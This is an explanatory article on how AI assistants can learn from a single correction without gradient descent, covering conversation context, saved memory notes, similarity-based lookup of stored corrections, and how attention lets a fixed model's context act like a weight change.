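# Learning from a single interaction without gradient descent, and what learning in context or in weights means for safety

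## What it means for a system to learn from one interaction

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that turn text into more text. The numbers inside a model, called weights, usually stay fixed once a company puts it into service. A user's correction can have a lasting effect, a brief one or none, depending on the software around the model and on whether anyone changes the model itself. Where a lesson is stored matters for safety because it affects who can read the lesson, who can remove it and what else it disrupts.

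Suppose a user at a company asks an assistant about an invoice dated 03/04/2026, and the assistant gives the date as 4 March. The user replies that the company's files write the day first, so the invoice is from 3 April. The assistant corrects itself. A week later, the same user asks about a file dated 05/06/2026.

The lesson could still be stored in any of four forms. The correction may remain in the conversation, where the model reads it again before each reply. The software may have saved a note ("this company writes the day first") to show the model in later conversations. An engineer may have made a weight edit, changing a small part of the model's numbers so that it treats this company's dates differently. Or the engineer may have fine-tuned the model by training it further on examples of day-first dates.

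### Weights and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units that pass signals to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between units. Together the weights determine what the model outputs for a given input. A model's habit of reading 03/04 as 4 March, for example, comes from a great many weights acting together, and the same weights contribute to other answers.

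Training sets the weights. They start out random, and the training program then adjusts them over and over by gradient descent:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for a measure of the model's error on some examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight rose a little. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the model gives the right answer, 3 April, a probability of 0.2. A common error measure is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. If repeated steps raise the probability to 0.8, the error falls to about 0.22.

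The first and largest stage of training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the resulting model with new examples, usually far fewer. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights behind them. A weight edit is a narrower change, calculated to alter one fact or response. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes such methods as suited to isolated factual updates rather than a steady stream of new material. The dates lesson doesn't quite fit that description, since it is a rule about many files.

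Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. For example, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on them, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out. A model whose weights stay fixed during use is called frozen.

### Context and external memory

A frozen model can still give different answers when its input changes. Its context is everything it reads when it produces an answer, including the developer's instructions, any attached files and the conversation so far. A mechanism called attention allows a sentence near the start of the context to affect words the model produces much later. Researchers call this change in behaviour "in-context learning", and Transformer dates the first demonstration of it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Context size is limited, but the limit can be large. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take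 in roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels.

When the user starts a new chat, the old conversation is no longer in the context. External memory works around this by having software keep records outside the weights, in a database or text file, and later copy some of them into the context. Choosing which records to copy is called retrieval, and many systems choose by similarity to the user's question. Claude's apparent memory of its users works this way, according to Transformer.

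### The model and the system around it

The saved note means we have to distinguish "model" from "system", which people often use interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) surveyed definitions in academic papers and regulatory and technical documents, and found the boundary between the two very unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights and similar numbers) and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface for input and output, and the configuration that connects the parts.

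They then classify the parts of a typical assistant by whether they belong to the model. The weights do, while a database of notes is outside the model but can be a component of the system. The temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of words is, is also outside the model. An adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that engineers attach to a frozen model, counts as part of the model even though the original weights have not changed.

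A weight edit or fine-tuning changes the model, while a saved note changes the system but leaves the model unchanged. A correction made in the conversation is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues treat a user's message as data passing through the system rather than part of it. For the question of learning, it makes more sense to count everything that shapes the model's input as part of the system, since the user sees the answer change either way.

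### An agent with memory, in two equations

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked*, write down how an assistant with a frozen model and an external memory works:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(u_t, W_t, R(M_t, u_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \text{WRITE}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

At turn t of the conversation, the user writes u_t and the assistant answers a_t. The model π_θ, with weights θ, maps input to output. W_t is the working context, which contains the recent turns of the current session, and M_t is the memory that persists between sessions. R retrieves the entries in M_t that are relevant to the user's message. After the assistant answers, WRITE produces the memory for the next turn.

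In the dates case, u_1 is the question about 03/04/2026, the memory M_1 is empty, and a_1 is the wrong answer. The correction arrives as u_2, and WRITE may add a note, which would be part of M_3. If the user asks about 05/06/2026 straight away, the correction is still in W_3 and the assistant can answer 5 June without any memory. If the user instead asks a week later in a new session, the working context contains only the new question, so the right answer depends on WRITE having saved the lesson and R finding it.

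The θ has no t attached to it, because the weights are the same at every turn. Describing an edit or fine-tuning takes a more general equation, such as the one in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026):

$$\theta_k = \mathcal{U}_k(\theta_{k-1}, \mathcal{D}_k)$$

At stage k an update operator U takes the learner as it stood and some new data D, and returns the learner's next state. The operator may change weights, rewrite a prompt, write to external memory, attach an adapter or do nothing. (θ therefore stands for more here than it did above.)

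Some designs replace the earlier conversation with a note at every turn. In *Continuous Context Management* (2026), the model writes an updated memory with each action. Its next input contains the task, that memory and the newest observation, but not the earlier transcript. If the model left the day-first rule out of its memory, it would lose the rule on the next turn, while still working on the same task.

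### A test for an update

An update is a change in how a system answers a later input, caused by an earlier interaction. We can test for one by giving a correction about date format to one of two identical copies of the system and a neutral remark to the other, then asking both the same question about a date. Models' answers are usually partly random, so one answer from each copy isn't enough. If the corrected copy reads 03/04 as 3 April in 97 of 100 runs and the other copy does so in 30 of 100, the correction caused an update.

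Xie and colleagues used a large version of this comparison to study whether assistants delete information when users ask them to. They wrote 50 long dialogues, each in two versions. One version contained requests to forget something, and the other replaced each request and the assistant's confirmation with small talk of about the same length. The two versions were otherwise identical. They then asked each question alone in a new session, so the answer had to come from the memory.

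The EU's AI Act has a related notion called adaptiveness, which *Recital 12* in its preamble describes as self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use. The law firm CMS, summarising the European Commission's guidelines in *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, adds that such a system can produce different results for the same inputs. Neither description requires the weights to change.

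Passing the test shows very little about the kind of update, so four further questions are worth asking each time: whether one interaction was enough, whether the change lasts after the session ends, whether it applies to new cases (such as 05/06/2026 in a file nobody has mentioned), and whether gradient descent produced it. For the dates lesson, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Where the lesson sits | One interaction enough? | Survives the session? | Reaches new dates? | Gradient descent? |
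|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | No | Usually, within the chat | No |
| Saved note | Yes | Yes, if the software saves and retrieves it | Depends on the note's wording and on retrieval | No |
| Weight edit | Yes, for a single fact | Yes | Uncertain | Often, for part of the calculation |
| Fine-tuning | Possible, though engineers normally use many examples | Yes | Depends on the examples | Yes |

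The "no" entries in the last column need a qualification. Gradient descent trained the model, which could already read day-first dates before the interaction. The user only had to specify which of two familiar conventions applied. If the user had invented a new calendar, that one sentence would have had to convey much more information.

A saved lesson most easily falls short when it is applied to new cases. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) warns that text extracted from a single experience may overfit it, meaning that the text suits the original example but fails elsewhere. For example, the note "The invoice of 03/04/2026 is from 3 April" is true but useless for the next file. A more useful note from the same exchange would be "Dates in this company's files put the day first", which applies to all of the company's files.

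### Hard cases

Suppose the software keeps a cache, a table of past questions with their answers. After the correction, it stores 3 April beside the question about the invoice, and whenever someone repeats that question word for word, it returns the stored answer without running the model. This passes the test because one interaction was enough, the change outlasts the session, and nobody ran gradient descent. Calling it learning sounds generous only because the update affects a single question.

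A changed setting is similar. If the user opens a menu and selects day-first dates, later answers differ, so the change passes the test for an update. But the user made the change, and could do so only because a developer had foreseen the problem and built the setting. That hardly counts as self-learning in the sense of the EU recital. If the assistant changes the same setting in response to the user's remark, the system itself has turned a sentence into a lasting change, which is hard to distinguish from saving a note.

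If an assistant follows a correction only until the chat ends, a test for learning will give different results depending on when it is run. The assistant will behave differently from an uncorrected copy within that chat, but the same as the copy in a new chat. Both results are correct, so whether the assistant learned has no single answer until the tester specifies when the later input is given.

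The last case is a note that the software stores but never retrieves. Storing it changes the memory but not the answers, so by this test there is no update for the questions asked. The note can become an update later if a differently worded question causes the software to retrieve it. The same test applies to weights. If fine-tuning changes millions of them and the model still reads 03/04 as 4 March, it has not learned the lesson.

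Memory systems fail between storing a fact and answering a question about it often enough to matter. Xie and colleagues tested six systems on facts the user had stated earlier, using the dialogues without forget requests. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, the systems answered between 50.4% and 93.3% of the questions correctly. LangMem scored lowest with that model, but it reached 92.0% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and only 21.9% with Qwen3-32B-AWQ. The same memory software can therefore work well or poorly depending on the model that runs it. These figures are only a loose guide to learning from one interaction, since the dialogues could mention a fact more than once.

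### What people disagree about

A system can learn from a single interaction without gradient descent, either through a correction in the conversation or through a note that the software saves and later retrieves. Transformer disagrees because it defines learning as a model updating its weights, so an assistant that consults stored notes "can't actually learn from its mistakes". That fairly describes the model, but the user with the invoices is dealing with the whole system, which now gets the dates right.

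Even with the definitions settled, researchers disagree about how much this sort of learning can do. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, accept that stored information can immediately improve a model's later behaviour without changing its parameters. But they argue that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or its users' needs, and they want occasional weight updates alongside the memory. By contrast, the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in *Transformer*, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

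Durability is also in dispute, and a system can forget what it learned even when its weights don't change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* taught one small model, Qwen3-8B, three unrelated tasks in turn (tool use, finance questions, biology), with 500 training examples for each. A method called GEPA, which leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best, raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. A form of fine-tuning that kept the model close to its own earlier behaviour finished with all three scores at or above their starting points. Each task was learned from hundreds of examples, so these results do not count against the one-sentence correction about dates.

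The safety dispute starts from the fact that people can read and delete a note more easily than a change spread across billions of weights. But the software may put that note into every later conversation, so a note that is wrong or that someone planted could affect all of them.

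## Storing a correction and looking it up later

The simplest way to learn from one correction is to keep a table. When a user corrects an answer, the software adds a row that pairs the situation with the response the system should have given. Before answering a later question, the software looks for the most similar situation in the table. If that situation is similar enough, it uses the stored response. Otherwise the model answers as it would have without any corrections.

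The word-for-word cache is the strictest version of this table, and a single changed word defeats it. To recognise a rephrased question, the software needs a measure of similarity. It usually gets one from an encoder, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers known as an embedding. Training has adjusted the encoder so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The software then compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

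$$s(q,k) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(k)\|}$$

Here q is the new query, k is a stored situation, and E(q) and E(k) are their embeddings. If each embedding had two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

If the table contains pairs (k_i, r_i) of situations and responses, the whole learner fits in one rule:

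$$a(q) = \begin{cases} r_{i^*} & \text{if } s(q,k_{i^*}) \ge \tau \\ \pi_\theta(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } i^* = \arg\max_i \, s(q,k_i)$$

The software finds the nearest stored situation, which has index i*. If its score reaches the threshold τ, the software returns the stored response, so a single stored pair is enough to change an answer. Otherwise, the frozen model π_θ generates the answer.

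Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, give nearly the same rule for semantic caches, which save money by reusing a model's past answers when a similar question comes in. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms offer such caches. A store of corrections can use the same lookup, so experiments on these caches are evidence about how well the lookup works.

### Choosing the threshold

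Take the invoice again. The stored situation is "What is the date of the invoice marked 03/04/2026?", the stored response is "3 April 2026", and the threshold is 0.80. Three questions arrive, with invented scores:

- "What date is on the invoice marked 03/04/2026?" scores 0.83. This is a true match.
- "When did they bill us? It has 03/04/2026 at the top" scores 0.74. It is a paraphrase and ought to match.
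- "What is the total of the invoice marked 03/04/2026?" scores 0.81. It shares most of its words with the stored question but has nothing to do with how to read a date.

At 0.80 the software gets only the true match right. It misses the paraphrase, so the model answers 4 March again, and it replies to a question about money with a date. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes it makes:

| Question | Score | Threshold 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
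|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match | 0.83 | missed | correct | correct | correct |
| Paraphrase | 0.74 | missed | missed | missed | correct |
| Invoice total | 0.81 | left alone | left alone | false match | false match |

No threshold gets all three right, because the question about the total scores higher than the paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues show the general case: if a query that should not match scores at least as high as one that should, every threshold that admits the right one also admits the wrong one. The choice between 0.82 and 0.70 depends on which mistake does more harm. A missed case leaves the user with the error that existed before the correction, while a false match can spoil an answer that the model would have got right.

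Retrieval therefore determines which new questions a correction applies to, which is the hard part of learning. The result depends on the encoder and the threshold, and neither was chosen with date formats in mind.

Real caches have the same problem. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites work on a design called vCache, which showed that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. Raising the threshold doesn't reliably fix this. *InstCache* (2024) tested GPTCache, a widely used cache, and found that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 cut the share of queries it answered from 22.00% to 17.68%. After using DeepSeek V3 to judge whether the matched questions were similar, the paper concluded that a match was not a reliable sign that two questions meant the same thing.

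A threshold also has to be set for a particular encoder. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), the median cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.55 with an encoder called MiniLM. With another encoder, gte-base, two random queries scored above 0.55 on average, so a threshold of 0.55 would have matched almost everything. The comparable threshold for gte-base was 0.85. Replacing the encoder without adjusting the threshold therefore changes which queries each stored correction applies to.

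Some newer caches replace the fixed threshold with an error budget, which is the share of wrong answers the operator will tolerate. The cache learns from past results which matches it can use without exceeding that budget. In the version that *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes, the cache learns from every call to the model, since the fresh answer shows whether the stored one would have been correct.

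That would backfire with corrections. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that a budget of this kind limits disagreement with the model rather than actual error. In the paper's tests of a vCache-style cache, 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong, which was close to the model's own error rate. When the stored response is a user's correction, the model's fresh answer will probably repeat the mistake the user corrected, so the cache would count the correction as the error.

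A language model could instead check each match before the software uses it. It would probably reject a match between a question about a total and a question about a date. The check adds a model call to many requests, which causes delay and removes much of the reason for having a cache. The extra call is easier to accept for a store of corrections, which is meant to make answers right rather than to save model calls.

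### Nearest neighbours, past cases and exceptions

Answering from the most similar stored example is one of the oldest methods in machine learning. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, analysed the rule that gives a new item the label of the closest labelled item. They proved that, with unlimited examples, this rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible method.

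An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that among items just like the new one, 90% have label A and 10% have label B. The best policy is to always guess A, which is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of one such item, so it is wrong whenever the two labels differ, which happens in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Cover (1982) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that half the information in an infinite sample is in the nearest neighbour.

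The proof relies on the neighbour being practically identical to the new item, which unlimited examples guarantee. When a system has stored only one correction, the nearest neighbour may be far from the new item. The threshold is meant to reject neighbours that are too far away to help.

Researchers in the 1980s built a richer version, case-based reasoning, which stores whole problems with their solutions. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain the result. Their first example is a doctor who examines a patient, remembers someone with similar symptoms two weeks earlier, and reuses that diagnosis. In the invoice exchange, the user's correction is the revision and the saved row is what the system retains.

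Someone must decide which features of a case the software will use to find it again, which Aamodt and Plaza call the indexing problem. The doctor, for example, has to be reminded of an earlier patient by the symptoms, not by hair colour. Some early systems compared surface features. Others used stored general knowledge about the subject to explain why two cases were alike, which worked better where such knowledge existed, but the knowledge took effort to build. For the invoice, the company's name is a good index and the amount due is a bad one, but a single corrected example doesn't show this.

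A third tradition, ripple-down rules, leaves that decision to a person. It grew out of the difficulty of maintaining Garvan ES1, a 1980s medical system that added comments to patients' biochemistry reports. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains the method with an example about animals. The system has a rule that anything that croaks is a frog, and it stores the frog that prompted the rule. It then wrongly labels a toad as a frog because the toad also croaks. The expert supplies the right answer and picks a feature that separates the toad from the stored frog, such as its short back legs. The software adds an exception to the frog rule so that an animal that croaks and has short back legs is labelled a toad.

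Correcting one case added one exception. In the purest form of the method, nobody deletes or rewrites a rule, so a new exception can only override the rule directly above it. The expert must choose a condition that does not apply to the stored frog, known as a cornerstone case, which preserves the older lesson.

The expert can still give a rule the wrong scope, and the mistake is found only when the system gets a case wrong. In one version of Richards's example, the rule for leopards is that they have black spots. The toad also has black spots, so the system calls it a leopard, and the expert has to add another exception.

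Ripple-down rules can also correct the output of a system that nobody wants to alter. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using them as a wrapper around such a system, which machine learning may have produced. The system's conclusion stands unless a rule overrides it. One published application improved the detection of duplicate invoices. For an AI assistant, the default would be the model's own reading of a date. The first exception would be "if the file belongs to this company, the day comes first". If the company's American office turned out to write the month first, an expert would attach a second exception to the first.

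The method scales reasonably well, since the first such system in clinical use grew to about 2,000 rules. But it needs an expert who can name the feature that matters and software that can check for it, and an ordinary user typing a complaint into a chat window provides neither.

### MemPrompt

Language models made it possible to store the user's complaint itself. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) added a memory of users' corrections to GPT-3 without changing its weights. When a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 took this as a request for a word that sounds similar and answered "wood". The user explained that "similar to" means similar in meaning. On the next request, for a word similar to "surprised", the system retrieved that explanation and GPT-3 answered "amazed".

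The system has three parts. The memory is a table that pairs each misunderstood question with the user's feedback. The lookup compares a new question with the stored ones. If the similarity passes a threshold, which was 0.9 for the tasks about words, the combiner attaches the stored feedback to the new question. GPT-3's prompt also included a few worked examples of questions with clarifications attached, to show how to use them.

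In MemPrompt, the model states how it understood the question along with its reply, as in "the homophone for sighted is cited". Users comment on that understanding, so they don't need to know the right answer. A user who wanted a synonym can see from the word "homophone" that the model misunderstood. The invoice assistant could do the same by replying "Reading the month first, the invoice is from 4 March". A model can describe the task wrongly and still answer correctly, but Madaan and colleagues found this rare in their tasks.

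They tested MemPrompt by simulating users with a program that supplied feedback from the dataset when GPT-3 made a mistake. One task asked for synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions or example sentences, in varied wording. Without memory, GPT-3 understood 37% of the questions. A version that added the most recent feedback to the prompt, whether or not it was relevant, reached 80%. MemPrompt, which retrieved only the relevant feedback, reached 98%. When GPT-3 understood a question, it almost always answered correctly.

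These scores come from a long run of questions during which the memory filled up, so they don't measure the effect of a single correction. The task also suits retrieval unusually well. A user can want only five things, and two questions that begin "what is akin to" look alike and need the same clarification, so one correction can serve many later questions.

On a second task, unscrambling words, selecting the feedback did not improve accuracy. The growing prompt scored 0.91 and MemPrompt 0.90, compared with 0.77 without memory. The growing prompt cost about three times as much to run and could not exceed GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Current models accept far longer inputs, so a user with a few dozen corrections could now include all of them in the context every time and avoid lookup errors.

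On moral judgments, feedback raised accuracy by 11 or 12 points, which is useful but much less than the 61-point gain on the first task. The model read a short description of a situation, said what kind of moral question it raised, and judged the behaviour. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.0% when the feedback was one of ten categories, such as harm or loyalty. It rose from 34.4% to 45.2% when the feedback was a general principle in ordinary language and the situations were longer.

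Retrieval explains part of the difference. MemPrompt assumes that similar questions need similar feedback, which is often untrue of moral situations. Madaan and colleagues give the example of Tom, who hated skating because he had no sense of balance, and Jordyn, who was trying to improve at soccer. Both situations are about practising to get better, but their descriptions share hardly any words. To connect such cases, they trained another model to predict what feedback a new situation would need, then searched the memory for the stored feedback closest to that prediction. The score was 45.2% with this method and 38.5% with an ordinary comparison of embeddings, so most of the improvement over 34.4% depended on a retriever trained beforehand by gradient descent.

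In a sample of cases where the model still stated the wrong understanding, bad retrieval was behind about a third of the errors. Irrelevant feedback led to 18% of them. Another half came from the model focusing on an unimportant detail, and bad retrieval led to 30% of those. In one case, a man felt great after looking at a former girlfriend's photos because she was no longer as pretty. The system retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, but the case was about judging people by their appearance.

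### FBNet

A correction can fail because the system doesn't find it, or because the system finds it but cannot apply it. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), a slightly earlier project by some of the same researchers, measured these failures separately. In its system, FBNet, a frozen model writes plans for everyday goals, such as going to see an alligator. One plan allowed driving to the zoo before getting into the car. The user's feedback was "Get in a car before driving", and a second model, the corrector, had to turn that general remark into a specific change to the plan.

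To test the corrector, the researchers gave it the right feedback for each faulty plan. It produced exactly the expected repair 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a version trained without feedback. They summarise the gain as up to 30 points. Exact matching counts "choose a book" as wrong when the reference repair is "pick a book", and they estimate that the true success rate was nearer 70%.

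They then tested whether stored feedback helped with new plans. They altered 72 plans from the test set, sometimes by swapping a word (box for carton) but mostly by analogy, so that a plan for lifting blinds became one for opening an oven door. They put these in a stream with the originals. The system had to find the feedback from the matching plan by itself, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. The paper's summary reports an improvement of up to 7 points, but its detailed results show almost 10, from 6.9% to 16.7%.

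On 72 plans, those percentages amount to about 5 correct repairs without feedback and 12 with it. When the researchers supplied the right feedback directly, the number rose only to 16. Retrieval therefore lost about 4 repairs, and the corrector failed on most of the remaining plans even with the right feedback. Every altered plan also had a counterpart in the stream, which made the test easier. The original test set had no such pairs, and how often real users repeat an old problem in a new form will vary by workplace.

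Tandon and colleagues also gave the corrector feedback meant for a different plan. Its score fell to 3%, slightly below the 3.5% it got with no feedback, so a false match wiped out the entire benefit of feedback. The score could hardly have fallen further, because the baseline on this task was already close to zero. With irrelevant advice, the score of a modern assistant that answers most questions correctly could fall much further.

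FBNet learns only partly without gradient descent. Saving a new remark takes one interaction and changes no weights, but the corrector could use such remarks only because the researchers had first fine-tuned it on 843 examples of faulty plans, feedback and repairs. MemPrompt needed only a few examples in the prompt, since GPT-3 was already much better than FBNet's corrector at following an instruction in plain English.

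### What to store

One of the systems described so far stores an answer as its response, and another stores an explanation. The choice of what to store matters at least as much as the threshold, because even a perfect lookup can return only what the record contains. Three kinds of record are common: the corrected answer, a general rule, and the whole episode, which includes the question, the mistaken reply, the correction and any steps that led to the right result.

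| Stored record | Same question again | New date, same company | Another company's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "3 April 2026" | Right | Wrong if used | Probably wrong if used |
| Rule: "Dates in this company's files put the day first" | Right | Right | No effect, if the model respects the limit |
| Episode: the full exchange | Right | Right, if the model works out the rule | Depends on whether the model notices the limit |

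A stored answer can be reused only for questions that need the same answer. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested this with similar but never identical requests, such as finding different items in an online shop. Every answer that GPTCache reused was wrong. A cache that learned the requests' common pattern and filled in the details handled over 97% of them, with about 2% of its responses wrong. It could not learn the pattern from a single request and needed several similar ones, four by default.

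A correction stored as a rule has to be generalised when the rule is written. This is easy if the user states the rule outright, as the user with the invoices did. If the user only says "no, it's 3 April", the software or the model must guess whether the correction applies to this invoice, this supplier, this company or every date. A guess that is too broad repeats the mistake in the example of the leopard with black spots. The rule also leaves out whatever its author thought unimportant, and later readers can't recover those details from the rule alone.

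If a correction is stored as an episode, the lesson doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The model can draw a different one for each new question, including lessons that nobody thought of at the time. But an episode takes up more of the context, and its irrelevant details may mislead the model, as happened when GPT-3 focused on the wrong part of a moral situation.

Episodes can also preserve a method. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish adapting an old solution from replaying the steps that produced it, which can give a different result when the facts are different. *Many Steps into One* compared a method similar to replaying with a semantic cache. Its system re-ran a derivation it had already verified and was right in 25% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, while the cached answers were about as accurate as the live model, at 8% to 38%. The comparison somewhat favors replaying, because the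 cached answers had not been verified. A cache of verified answers for exact repeats almost never returned an outdated answer, but it could answer only 13% of queries in one step.

Software can keep more than one record of the same correction. Systems that use ripple-down rules keep both the rule, which determines the answer, and the case that prompted it, which can be checked when the next exception comes up. If an assistant saved the day-first rule together with the original exchange, someone who later came across an invoice with the month first could check whether the user had meant the whole company or a single supplier.

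## How a fixed model learns from its context

A stored note about date formats has no effect until the model reads it. Reading the note changes the model's answer without changing its weights, because the model combines each new word with the words before it, including those in the note.

### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each token's vector separately.

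Inside the attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights. The results are called the token's query, key and value. To process the current token, the model compares its query q with the key k_j of every token up to that point, turns the scores into shares, and adds up the values v_j in those proportions:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}}$$

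The shares α_j are positive and add up to 1. The step that produces them is called softmax.

Suppose the assistant is processing 05/06/2026, and the word "first" from the user's correction scores 2 while two other tokens score 0. The shares are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Suppose also that a 1 in some position of a token's value steers later layers towards reading the day first. If the value of "first" has a 1 in that position and the other two have a 0, the output has 0.79 there. Without the correction it would have 0. The three matrices are the same in both cases, and only the input text has changed. A real attention layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, each called a head, and few heads have a role this simple.

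### Induction heads

Researchers have worked out what some attention heads do. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared once. It depends on another head in an earlier layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

Take the sequence A B C A B, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses as its example. The natural continuation is C. The earlier head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector:

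| Position | Token | Information the earlier head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A came before |
| 3 | C | B came before |
| 4 | A | C came before |
| 5 | B | A came before |

The model is now at position 5, where the token is B. The induction head's query matches keys that contain "B came before", and only position 3 has such a key. The head therefore takes most of its value from position 3, where the token is C, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

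The procedure works for any tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. If a user mentions a supplier with the invented name Zorvex Plimm, the same two heads make "Plimm" more likely after the next "Zorvex". The model has learned the pair from a single example, without any change to its weights.

Gradient descent built the induction heads during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found a short early phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that movement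 along just three directions in weight space accounts for the appearance of the induction head in a simplified transformer.

It is less certain how much of in-context learning these heads account for. Disabling them in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, which is strong evidence that they help cause it. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that large models contain fuzzier versions of these heads, which match a token to a similar earlier one and predict something similar to what followed it. This would again be nearest-neighbour lookup, but inside the model. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, heads whose outputs compactly represent the whole task.

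### The context as a change of weights

The effect of context can also be described more generally, without referring to particular heads. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a block given some context produces the same output as it would without the context but with slightly different weights.

Let x be the query, meaning here the token being processed, and C the context before it. A(x) is the attention layer's output for x alone, and A(C, x) is its output with the context present. W is the first matrix of weights in the feed-forward layer, and T is the output of the whole block. The theorem, in its simplest form, is:

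$$T_W(C,x) = T_{W+\Delta W}(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}, \qquad \delta A = A(C,x)-A(x)$$

To prove this, it is enough to show that (W + ΔW)A(x) equals W A(C, x), because everything after the first matrix depends only on the product of that matrix and the attention output. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W δA, because A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels the denominator. Adding W A(x) then gives W A(C, x). The proof requires only that A(x) isn't zero.

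A case with two numbers per vector can be checked by hand. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(C,x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The context has added δA = (0, 1), and W δA is also (0, 1). The length of A(x) is 1, so

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

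The original weights give W(1, 1) = (2, 1) with the context and W(1, 0) = (2, 0) without it. The changed weights give the same result without the context as the original weights give with it, since (W + ΔW)(1, 0) = (2, 1).

Now take a second query, with A(x′) = (0, 1), and suppose the context shifts it by exactly the same amount, to (0, 2). The formula gives a different matrix:

$$\Delta W'=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

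This produces the right result, (0, 2). The first ΔW would have produced (0, 1), the block's output for this query without context. So a weight change that reproduces the effect of a correction on one question may do nothing for another, even though the text of the correction is the same.

ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Some deliberate weight edits have this form too. Of the matrices that satisfy the equation, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries. Real transformer blocks have a connection that carries the attention output around the feed-forward layer, so the full theorem also includes a change to the biases, which are added constants. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the context and the outputs with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

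Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in a text and to the normalisation steps used in standard transformers. Each position needs its own weight change. They tested the theory on regression and suggested testing it on language models next.

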